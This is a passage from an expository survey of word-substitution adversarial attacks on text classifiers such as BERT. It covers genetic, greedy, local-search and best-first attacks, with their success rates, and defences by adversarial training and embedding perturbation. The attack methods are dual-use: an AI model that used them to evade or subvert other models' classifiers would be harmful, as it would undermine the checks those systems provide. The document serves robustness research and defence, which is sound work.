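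Ren and colleagues compared several searches on a convolutional network that classified 86.6% of IMDB reviews correctly. Swapping in random synonyms until the label changed reduced its accuracy to 45.4%. Going through the words in reading order and choosing the most damaging synonym for each reduced it to 10.0%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.5%. All three figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy over the substitutions PWWS allowed, which included some name swaps as well as synonyms. Someone who tried only random synonyms would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 39.9 percentage points.

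Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words on average. The attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0%. The bound for the convolutional network is exact, because robust accuracy can't be below zero. BERT's robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 13.6%.

### The genetic attack

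A ranked search works on a single text and never goes back to a word it has changed. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues instead keeps a population of 60 altered versions of the text and combines them, as follows:

1. It makes each version by choosing a word at random, with a preference for words that have many neighbours. It tries the permitted substitutes for that word and keeps the one that gives the wrong label it is aiming for the highest probability.
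2. It runs the classifier on all 60 versions and stops if the best one gets the wrong label.
3. Otherwise, it copies the best version into the next generation and fills the other 59 places with "children". For each child, it draws two parents, favouring those that give the wrong label a high probability, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random.
4. It makes one more substitution in each child, as in step 1, and returns to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

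The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier was right about 90% of the time without an attack, so its accuracy under attack was roughly 3%. Repeating step 1 on a single text, without a population, succeeded on only 52%, which would have suggested an accuracy under attack of about 43%. The full attack took 43.5 seconds per success, even though Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words.

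On SNLI, the attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples. It could change only the second sentence of each pair, and at most a quarter of that sentence's words. These sentences average nine words, so the attack could usually change only two. Some of the remaining 30% may have had no adversarial version, but the attack's failure doesn't prove this. Liu and colleagues later replaced the genetic algorithm with their own search, without changing how the attack chose substitutes. On their selection of SNLI examples, the success rate rose from 33.8% to 42.8%, so the genetic algorithm had missed adversarial sentences for at least 9% of the examples. Their search also needed only 128 queries per example, instead of 2,989.

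### Two swaps that work only together

A small example shows how greedy search can miss the worst case. Consider a classifier with two labels that computes a raw score, or logit, for each. Let the wrong label's logit be 0 and the correct label's be $z$. The probability of the correct label is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The attacker can swap two words, each of which has one substitute:

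| Swaps made | Correct-label logit | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.127 | Correct |
| Either one | 2.5 | 0.079 | Correct |
| Both | −1 | 1.313 | Wrong |

Each of the two swaps lowers the loss on its own, so a greedy search that accepts only increases stops at 0.127. The worst case, with both swaps made together, has a loss about ten times higher, and the model gets that sentence wrong.

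A network needs only one ReLU unit to behave like this. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the attacker has made the corresponding swap and 0 otherwise, and let

$$z = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5b - 4\max(0,\,a+b-1).$$

The last term is the ReLU unit, which is active only when the attacker has made both swaps. HotFlip's estimate also fails here, because the unit is inactive at the original sentence and so contributes nothing to the gradient. The first-order prediction for both swaps together is $z = 3$.

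TextFooler would reject both swaps. PWWS would find the worst case because it doesn't check whether a swap helps, though in other texts this means it makes swaps that weaken the attack. The genetic attack would almost certainly find it too. Its first generation would contain versions with one swap or the other, and a child of two versions with different swaps has a one in four chance of inheriting both. Step 4 can also add the missing swap.

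### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general by showing that it is at least as hard as subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. A fast search could still provably get close to the best attack for certain kinds of classifier.

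The property they used is submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score an attacker can obtain for the wrong label by changing only words at the positions in $S$. The function is submodular if, for any sets of positions $X\subseteq Y$ and any position $i$ outside $Y$,

$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y).$$

In other words, being able to change one more position helps an attacker less if they can already change more of the text. By a classical result, if $f$ is submodular and never negative, a greedy search that adds one position at a time reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest value possible with the same number of positions. This search may still be slow, because computing $f(S)$ can involve trying every combination of substitutes at the positions in $S$.

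With such a guarantee, a failed attack could prove that no attack within the budget would succeed. Suppose $f$ is the wrong label's probability in a task with two labels, and the greedy search raises it only to 0.30. The true maximum is then at most $0.30/0.632 = 0.475$, so no combination within the budget can change the label. The two-swap example breaks the condition, because access to the second word doesn't help the attacker on its own but helps a great deal once the attacker can change the first.

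Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of text and keeps each filter's strongest response. The proof requires windows that do not overlap, non-negative output weights and no softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities). It also considers only substitutes that do not lower any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. It must have a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function, which rules out ReLU because ReLU is convex. The theorem does not cover the recurrent network they attacked in their experiments, which had 512 hidden units.

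Liu and colleagues tested whether the objective is submodular for real classifiers. They took 100 examples from each of three datasets, using a different classifier for each dataset, and found that it was submodular for one of the 300 examples.

They also proposed a local search that starts from the original text. At each step, it makes a new swap, undoes an old one or exchanges one substitute for another, whichever helps most, and it stops when no change helps. It then also tries the text made from all the substitutes it has not used, if there is at most one per word. Under submodularity, the better of these two texts reaches at least a third of the optimum, or half if some word has more than two substitutes.

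In the two-swap example, local search stops immediately because neither swap helps on its own. The final check still finds the combination, because the unused substitutes are exactly the two swaps that work together. If either word had a second substitute that also didn't help on its own, the check would not apply and local search would also fail.

When $f$ is not submodular, the guarantee includes a correction for how far $f$ departs from submodularity, and a large departure can make the guarantee worthless. Liu and colleagues calculated the guarantee for one sentence from SST and found that local search was certain to raise the wrong label's probability to about 0.5. In practice, the search came close to the true maximum. However, to calculate the correction, they had to run the classifier on every sentence in the attack set, which already reveals the worst case.

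Even so, local search had a higher success rate than the search it replaced in 25 of 26 comparisons. Against BERT on short film reviews, it raised TextFooler's success rate from 78.6% to 92.9%, but used 614 queries per review instead of 128.

### How much the choice of search matters

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, argued that many papers had introduced a new search and a new set of substitutes at the same time, so nobody could tell which had raised the success rate. They ran the main searches with identical substitutes. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings:

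| Search | Success rate | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Importance by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 189 |
| Importance as in PWWS | 35.3% | 259 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Greedy over all words | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of altered texts, but mixes each one with its own best version so far and the best version any member has found. Searching in TextFooler's word order left 66.3% of the reviews looking robust, but particle swarm showed that at most 52.8% were. A better search might lower that figure further, by an unknown amount.

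The searches differed much less on short film reviews, where each succeeded on 17% to 22%. The three best tied at 21.8%, which suggests that few other sentences were vulnerable, though all three may have missed the same ones. The choice of substitutes mattered more than the search. With substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, even the simple greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of the Yelp reviews.

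This makes some recent results hard to interpret. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduces GAversary, a genetic attack that chooses substitutes to fit the four words on either side. On short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE and 59.8% for A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient. On AG News, accuracy fell less, from 95.1% to 73.2%, but still further than under the other two attacks. GAversary changed about 21% of the words in the film reviews, against 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T, and it had no limit on how far the meaning could change. Its success may therefore be due as much to the wider range of substitutions it was allowed as to a better search.

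Other recent work assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted label, with no probabilities. Such attacks usually swap in random synonyms until the label changes and then try to bring the text closer to the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, criticised existing attacks for doing this greedily, settling one word at a time and never returning to it, so that they cannot reach some combinations. Their attack keeps trying random new synonyms for the words it has already changed. It sometimes accepts a worse text, and it favours positions where changes have often led to a wrong label. They reported that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. A label-only attack can prove that a model is not robust on a text, but it cannot measure the loss.

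### Checking every sentence

To find out how much an attack misses, one has to know the true worst case. Huang and colleagues ran their classifiers on every sentence in the attack set and compared the results with HotFlip's. In one set of experiments the attacker could swap up to three words for synonyms. In the others, the attacker could make typos by replacing characters with a neighbouring key on the keyboard. They tested ordinarily trained models and models trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip:

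| Changes allowed | Largest attack set | Training | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 synonyms | 5,136 | Ordinary | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | 5,136 | Adversarial | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, 3 typos | 1,436,026 | Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, 3 typos | 1,436,026 | Adversarial | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| AG News, 2 typos | 260,282 | Ordinary | 75.4% | 65.1% |
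| AG News, 2 typos | 260,282 | Adversarial | 85.5% | 81.6% |

HotFlip's estimate of robustness to synonym substitutions was within about two percentage points of the true figure, but for typos on SST it made the adversarially trained model look almost three times as robust as it was. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" as negative, and HotFlip failed to find typos that changed the label, even though changing "seen" to "sern" switched it to positive.

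The size of the attack set helps explain the difference. Suppose one altered sentence in 100,000 fools a model. A set of 5,136 sentences will usually contain none, so a failed attack correctly indicates that the model is robust. A set of 1.4 million will contain about 14, and a search that tries only a few sentences can easily miss them all. But size doesn't explain everything. The attack sets for AG News were up to 50 times larger than those for synonyms, yet HotFlip overestimated the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy by only 3.9 points. Two typos in a news item alter a much smaller share of the text than three typos in a single sentence, which may leave fewer ways to change the label.

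Adversarial training also changed how much HotFlip missed. For typos on SST, accuracy under HotFlip rose by 38.4 points but robust accuracy by only 15.5, so most of the apparent improvement was resistance to HotFlip specifically. For synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip rose by 5.5 points and robust accuracy by 4.8. On AG News, robust accuracy rose by 16.5 points, more than the 10.1-point rise in accuracy under HotFlip.

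These experiments support using HotFlip on single sentences with few synonyms, but there is no comparable check for long reviews because their attack sets are too large to enumerate.

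## Can attacks be run inside the training loop?

An altered sentence that fools a classifier keeps its original label, so it can serve as a training example. Researchers have chosen the altered sentence $\hat{x}$ in different ways:

- **Random augmentation** draws $\hat{x}$ at random from the attack set $A(x)$, without consulting the model.
- **Fixed adversarial examples** come from attacking an ordinarily trained model, with parameters $\theta_0$, once. A new model then trains on the results.
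- **Fresh attacks** target the model during its training, using its current parameters $\theta$.

An attack on the model with parameters $\theta$ turns the sentence $x$ into $a(x,\theta)$. Training on fresh attacks lowers $L(\theta, a(x,\theta), y)$, while training on fixed examples lowers $L(\theta, a(x,\theta_0), y)$, where $\theta_0$ is the parameters of the different model they were made to fool. Only fresh attacks approximate the min-max problem, because the inner maximisation is over sentences attacking the current model, and fixed examples stay the same however much that model changes. Raina and colleagues nevertheless described training on fixed examples in 2024 as the simplest and most common form of adversarial training for text, because attacking at every training step takes too much computation.

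### Why random and fixed examples fell short

Alzantot and colleagues made an early attempt using a fixed set of adversarial examples. They attacked their sentiment classifier on IMDB training reviews, added 1,000 successful adversarial examples to the training set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly, but it was no more robust to attacks on test reviews. This was a weak test of training on adversarial examples, because they made up only about 4% of the enlarged training set.

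A larger share did not help much on the same dataset. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) included a baseline that added fixed PWWS examples equal to 10% of the data. Under a new PWWS attack on IMDB, a recurrent network's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 29.3%, while a convolutional network's fell from 13.5% to 10.5%. The recurrent network gained more on AG News, from 63.0% to 72.8%.

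Jia and colleagues tried data augmentation, adding four random variants of each training example. On IMDB, this raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 7–10% to 33–35%. They tried up to 64 variants per review with the convolutional network but still could not reach high accuracy under attack. On SNLI, where the attacker can change only one short sentence, four variants raised accuracy from about 40% to 69–71%.

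Simple arithmetic suggests why length matters so much. Suppose 33 words in a review each have one substitute, and one version of each word raises the correct label's logit by 0.2 while the other lowers it by 0.2. In a random variant, these effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about $0.2\sqrt{33} \approx 1.15$. An attacker can choose the harmful version of every word and lower the logit by 6.6. Only one of the $2^{33}$ (about 8.6 billion) variants does this, so training will almost certainly never include it. With nine such words, the worst variant is one of 512.

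### Training on a lower bound

The loss that a fresh attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The attack's loss may fall during training because the worst-case loss has fallen, or because the attack has become worse at finding the worst case. Even a training loss of zero would not guarantee a low loss on the sentences the attack missed.

The two-swap classifier from the previous section shows how a flaw can survive adversarial training. A ReLU unit with a weight of $-4$ causes the classifier to fail when the attacker makes both swaps, but a greedy attack returns the original sentence. The unit is inactive on that sentence, so the gradient with respect to its weight is zero. Training on the sentence can raise the constant term in the logit, which helps a little, but it cannot correct the weight that causes the error.

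Many methods average the loss on the altered text with the loss on the original. The original is also in $A(x)$, so the average is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### The cost of a fresh attack

The genetic attack takes 43.5 seconds per review, so one pass through the 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take 12.6 days, and training usually needs several passes. Jia and colleagues rejected adversarial training as "prohibitively slow" for this reason.

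Memory is another obstacle. The sentence encoder that TextFooler uses to check similarity can use up to 9 GB of GPU memory. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, concluded that a single GPU could not run the attack while training a model such as BERT.

There are several ways to save time: make each attack cheaper, attack fewer texts, or attack less often.

### Fast gradient projection

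Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, made the attack cheap enough to run on every training example. Their method, FGPM, lists each word's synonyms in advance, using counter-fitted embeddings and a distance limit of 0.5. It then repeats these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at every position, in one backward pass.
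2. It scores each permitted swap by HotFlip's estimate of the rise in loss.
3. It makes the swap with the highest score and stops if the label is now wrong.

The attack may change up to a quarter of the words. "Projection" in its name refers to the score, which is the length of the gradient times the distance the swap moves the embedding in the gradient's direction.

FGPM took 8 seconds to attack a convolutional network on 200 AG News articles, compared with 122 seconds for PWWS and 965 for an improved genetic attack. At those speeds, one pass through the 120,000 training articles would take 80 minutes with FGPM and 6.7 days with the genetic attack. On a recurrent network, the same pass would take 4.8 hours with FGPM and 327 days with the genetic attack.

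FGPM was often about as effective as PWWS, but not always as effective as the genetic attack. On a recurrent network trained on questions from Yahoo! Answers, FGPM reduced accuracy to 17.0%, while the genetic attack reduced it to 5.5%.

For training, Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on the original and altered texts and added a logit-pairing term:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L(\theta,\hat{x},y)+\tfrac12\,\lVert F(x)-F(\hat{x})\rVert$$

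Here $F(x)$ is the list of logits for text $x$, so the last term penalises the model for giving the two versions different scores. The results for the convolutional network on AG News, with accuracy under attack measured on 200 articles, were:

| Training | Unmodified test set | FGPM | PWWS | Improved genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Fresh FGPM attacks | 92.3% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
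| Fresh FGPM attacks with logit pairing | 91.8% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Robustness carried over almost completely to PWWS and the genetic attack, two attacks not used in training. With logit pairing, the network classified 89.0% of the 200 articles correctly before any attack, and each attack lowered its accuracy by the equivalent of two articles.

It is unclear why logit pairing helps so much. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairing term but applied cross-entropy only to the original articles, accuracy under the genetic attack was 29.0%, no better than after ordinary training. The sample of 200 articles is also small.

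### A2T

Yoo and Qi's A2T ("Attacking to Training") is a version of TextFooler that needs less compute to run on large pretrained models. TextFooler runs the model once per word to rank the words by importance. A2T instead ranks them by the size of the gradient at their embeddings, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. It then goes through the words in that order, replacing each with the most damaging of up to 20 counter-fitted neighbours, until the model's predicted label changes.

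A2T also replaces TextFooler's sentence encoder with one that needs a tenth of the memory. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Changing only the word ranking reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds.

A2T may change at most 10% of the words in a text. Each substitute must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces and have a similar counter-fitted embedding, and the whole text must stay very similar to the original.

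Training starts with one ordinary epoch, or pass through the data, followed by three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, A2T attacks the current model, using at most 200 queries per text, until the number of successful attacks equals 20% of the training set. The examples can therefore be almost an epoch out of date by the time the model trains on them. A2T also discards texts on which the attack fails, although the hardest version it found might still have a high loss. Yoo and Qi tried shares larger than 20% on IMDB and found no improvement in robustness.

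They then attacked BERT with A2T, this time allowing 2,000 queries, and with four attacks that the training had not used. The table gives the attacks' success rates, so lower is better for the model:

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary training | IMDB, A2T training | SNLI, ordinary training | SNLI, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 53.3% | 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |
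| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

The improvement carried over partly to other attacks on IMDB but hardly at all on SNLI. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. The other attacks have different or looser rules about substitutes, so they can produce sentences that A2T could not have generated during training. Some of those sentences may no longer fit their original label, in which case the model would be wrong to keep predicting it.

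Yoo and Qi also found that adversarial examples made against one model can overstate another model's robustness. They collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinarily trained BERT on IMDB, and the A2T-trained model classified 94.0% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler directly against the A2T-trained model, the attack succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

A2T training had little effect on clean accuracy, which rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI. When Yoo and Qi took substitutes from BERT's fill-in-the-blank predictions instead, clean accuracy on SNLI fell to 87.9%. They suspected that many of these substitutes changed the meaning, which would have taught the model wrong labels.

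Training against TextFooler itself had much worse side effects. In *TextAttack*, a software library for such attacks, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network on 3,000 film-review sentences, periodically replacing the whole training set with new adversarial versions. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.9%, and accuracy under HotFlip fell from 64.6% to 55.8%. TextFooler's loose substitutions may be partly responsible for these losses, but so may the small dataset and the absence of original sentences from the adversarial epochs.

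### Random, fixed and fresh examples compared

The studies so far differ in their models, substitutes and attacks, so it is hard to tell how much fresh attacks matter. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compared all three kinds of training with the same substitutes, letting the attacker change at most 10% of the words.

They also introduced a stronger attack, best-first search. It keeps a queue of altered texts and always extends the one for which the model assigns the correct label the lowest probability, so it can return to an earlier text if a promising series of swaps fails. To save queries, it first masks each word to find the best position, then tries substitutes only there. An IMDB review has on average 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so this takes roughly 100 queries per step instead of 350.

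In training with fresh attacks, half of each batch consisted of original texts and half of texts attacked with up to 1,000 queries each. For the evaluation, Ivgi and Berant ran both TextFooler and best-first search with 2,000 queries, and counted a text as correct only if it withstood both:

| Training examples | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
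| One random variant | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5× |
| Eight random variants | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| Fixed, TextFooler | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56× |
| Fixed, best-first search | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Fresh, TextFooler | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
| Fresh, worst of 1,000 random variants | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249× |
| Fresh, best-first search | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

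SST-2 is a two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains reviews. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The models were BERT for SST-2 and RoBERTa, a related model, for BoolQ.

On IMDB, fresh TextFooler attacks took about as long as fixed ones but gave 18 points higher accuracy. Fixed TextFooler examples did no better than a single random variant, which took almost no time to make. Eight random variants beat both kinds of fixed examples in less than a seventh of the time. These results make fixed examples, though common, hard to justify for long texts.

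The advantage of fresh attacks nearly disappears on SST-2, where a sentence has only about 28 permitted versions on average. A few random variants already cover much of that set.

The most robust IMDB model also had slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary BERT, 94.2% compared with 93.4%. The obstacle is training time. If ordinary training takes an hour, training against best-first search takes more than 11 days.

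The quality of the search also matters. The IMDB model trained on fresh TextFooler attacks scored 84.2% against TextFooler but 69.7% against best-first search. Training had lowered the loss on the examples TextFooler could find but left many other errors in place. The model trained against best-first search scored 79.0% against that attack, 84.9% against TextFooler and 81.9% against a genetic attack it had not trained on. Training against a strong search thus seems to protect against other searches through the same substitutes. This is easier than the transfer A2T largely failed to achieve on SNLI, where the substitutes also changed.

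Bad labels probably do not explain most of the remaining errors. In a small study, graduate students correctly labelled 96.0% of IMDB reviews altered by best-first search, compared with 98.0% of the originals. The drop was larger on BoolQ, from 89.0% to 83.5%.

### Random substitution encoding

Wang and Wang's defence, random substitution encoding (RSE), does not search for worst-case substitutions. Each time a text comes up in training, RSE picks a substitution rate between two limits and replaces that share of the words, chosen at random, with random synonyms. The altered text replaces the original, so the training set does not grow, but the model sees a new variant in every epoch. Training therefore minimises the average loss over random variants instead of the maximum loss.

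RSE also makes random substitutions when the model classifies a new text. In the reported results, a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS rose from 13.5% to 81.2%, with clean accuracy at 87.8%. A recurrent network's accuracy under PWWS rose from 26.3% to 82.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%.

Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on random variants but used no randomness at test time, and it reached only 35.2% on IMDB. They used a different attack and set no limit on the number of changed words, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that much of RSE's protection comes from the random substitutions at test time.

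These substitutions can protect the model by undoing some of the attacker's swaps. They also make PWWS's measurements unreliable, because the model receives a different version of the text with every query, so a change in probability may come from the randomness rather than the swap being tested. Averaging the results of repeated queries would reduce this noise, so the network might score well below 81.2% against an attack designed for it.

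### How fresh do the examples need to be?

More recent work has tried to save computation by running the attack less often. *SemRoDe* (2024) generates adversarial examples only in the first epoch and reuses them, while training the model to give original and altered texts similar internal representations. It concludes from a comparison using BERT on short film reviews that new examples in every epoch "may not be necessary". This does not necessarily contradict Ivgi and Berant, who also found little difference between fixed and fresh examples on short film reviews, but it is weaker evidence about long texts.

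Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of reuse directly, though they perturbed embeddings instead of swapping words. Updating each perturbation only every third epoch cut training time by a third. Reuse again lowered accuracy more on longer texts. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB, but only from 62.3% to 60.1% on the shorter AG News texts.

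Yang and colleagues chose embeddings partly because a defender rarely knows which synonyms an attacker will use, and robustness falls sharply when the defender's synonym list differs from the attacker's. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) also avoids a fixed synonym list, but does so by having a large language model paraphrase the malicious training texts. It calls perturbations of a text's numerical features "very crude proxies" for real rewording. However, a model asked only to paraphrase does not search for the wording with the highest loss, so the method is closer to random augmentation than to the inner maximisation.

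## Can the embeddings be perturbed instead of the words?

Searching for the worst word substitutions is slow. Because embeddings are continuous, a single gradient shows how to change all of them at once to raise the loss. Miyato and colleagues used this gradient instead of a word search and trained the model on slightly altered embeddings.

### One step inside a ball

Write $s$ for the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector, and $r$ for the perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $r$ may be any vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, the permitted points form a ball around $s$, and the inner maximisation becomes

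$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, s+r, y).$$

For a small $r$, the loss is roughly $L(\theta,s,y)+g^\top r$, where $g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y)$. The second term is largest when $r$ points the same way as $g$ and is as long as the limit allows:

$$r_{\text{adv}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

Computing the perturbation $r_{\text{adv}}$ takes one forward and one backward pass and needs no list of synonyms. Training then lowers the sum of the losses at the original embeddings $s$ and the perturbed embeddings $s+r_{\text{adv}}$.

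In the earlier two-dimensional example, "terrible" was at $(-2, 1)$ and the gradient was $(0.3, -0.1)$, which has length 0.316. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the perturbation is $(0.95, -0.32)$. It moves the embedding to $(-1.05, 0.68)$ and raises the estimated loss by 0.316.

A model could make such perturbations harmless by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text.

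### Why a ball fits synonyms badly

Suppose the neighbourhood of "terrible" also contains "wonderful", which goes with many of the same nouns:

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| dreadful | $(-2.5, 0)$ | 1.12 |
| wonderful | $(-3.2, 1)$ | 1.20 |
| horrific | $(-1, 2)$ | 1.41 |

A ball of radius 1.15 excludes "wonderful" but also excludes the synonym "horrific". Enlarging the ball to radius 1.42 brings in both words, so the model would learn to give the same label to reviews with opposite meanings. No radius includes both synonyms and leaves out "wonderful". Dong and colleagues raised this objection when they proposed a different region.

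Long texts add another problem because the perturbation limit applies to the whole text. Replacing 33 words with substitutes that are each 1.41 away gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{33\times 2}\approx 8.1$. A ball large enough to contain this perturbation also lets the attacker move a single word by 8.1, nearly six times the distance to "horrific". Giving each word its own ball would solve this problem but not the one in the table.

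Almost all points in the ball also don't correspond to any text a person could write. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" moves the embedding a distance of 1.41 and raises the estimated loss by 0.20, while a step of the same length along the gradient raises it by 0.45. Much of the training may therefore teach the model to resist inputs that no attacker can produce.

The loss at $s+r_{\text{adv}}$ can be higher than the worst-case loss, because that point usually isn't a sentence in the attack set. It can also be lower, because the ball may exclude permitted words and a single step may not reach the highest loss in the ball. The loss at that point is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so experiments are needed to determine whether this kind of training protects against word substitutions.

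### Better accuracy on ordinary text

The method did reduce mistakes on unmodified text, as Miyato and colleagues intended. On IMDB, the error rate of a recurrent network fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations of a similar kind reduced it only to 7.20%. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it hardly changes the loss.

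The method also changed the embeddings. Among the nearest neighbours of "good", "bad" fell from third place to nineteenth. If the two words' embeddings are close, a small perturbation can turn one word into the other, so training pushes them apart.

The perturbations were small compared with the distances between words. A radius of 5 worked well on IMDB, where reviews average 239 words. If a perturbation of that size is spread evenly over an average review, each word moves by about 0.32. Two words drawn at random from the training text are typically about 23 apart, because each embedding has 256 numbers with a variance of 1.

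### Moving towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restricted the directions in which an embedding could move. For each word, they took the ten nearest words in the model's own embedding space and computed the direction $d_k$ to each, scaled to length 1. The perturbation of that word is a weighted sum of these directions:

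$$r(\alpha)=\sum_k \alpha_k d_k .$$

The same one-step formula gives the weights $\alpha_k$, with the gradient taken with respect to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the gradient for direction $k$ is $g^\top d_k$, which is HotFlip's estimate for the corresponding swap divided by the distance to the new word. In the example, the gradient is 0.14 for "horrific" and −0.04 for "dreadful".

The negative weight moves "terrible" away from "dreadful", possibly to a point where there is no word. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, pointed out this weakness and allowed each word to move towards only one neighbour. They also left most of the less affected words unchanged. When converted back to words, their perturbed texts had a higher probability under a language model than those of the two earlier methods. But the perturbed embedding still doesn't have to land on the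 neighbour it moves towards.

Restricting the directions did not reduce the gain in ordinary accuracy. On IMDB, Sato and colleagues measured an error rate of 6.08% with restricted directions and 6.12% with their own version of the unrestricted method. On short film reviews, the error rate fell from 15.84% to 14.24%.

The nearest words can include antonyms, so in one positive review the method moved "better" towards "worse". This helps show what the classifier relies on, but the training example is still labelled "positive". In a negative review, the method also fooled the classifier with a harmless swap, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie".

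### FreeLB takes several steps

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapted the idea to large pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Their method starts from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and takes $K$ steps of length $\alpha$ up the gradient:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(\theta,s+\delta_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L(\theta,s+\delta_t,y)\rVert}\Big).$$

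The projection $\Pi$ shortens the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it has become longer. Plain PGD training would use only the last perturbation to update the model. But the backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings also gives the gradient for the parameters, at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all $K$ steps and then makes one update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,s+\delta_t,y),$$

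where $\tau$ is the learning rate. This is "free" only in comparison with PGD, since each update still takes $K$ forward and backward passes instead of one.

Zhu and colleagues said they were interested in accuracy on ordinary text, not security. Their method, FreeLB, raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. They measured robustness by searching for harmful perturbations of the embeddings rather than by swapping words.

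They also argued that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter text, but this is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations contains every permitted sentence. For eight of the GLUE tasks, they capped the perturbation of the whole text at values from 0.15 to 0.6. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, put the average distance between two word embeddings in BERT at 1.48. Synonyms are probably closer than that, but balls this small are likely to miss many single swaps and most combinations of swaps.

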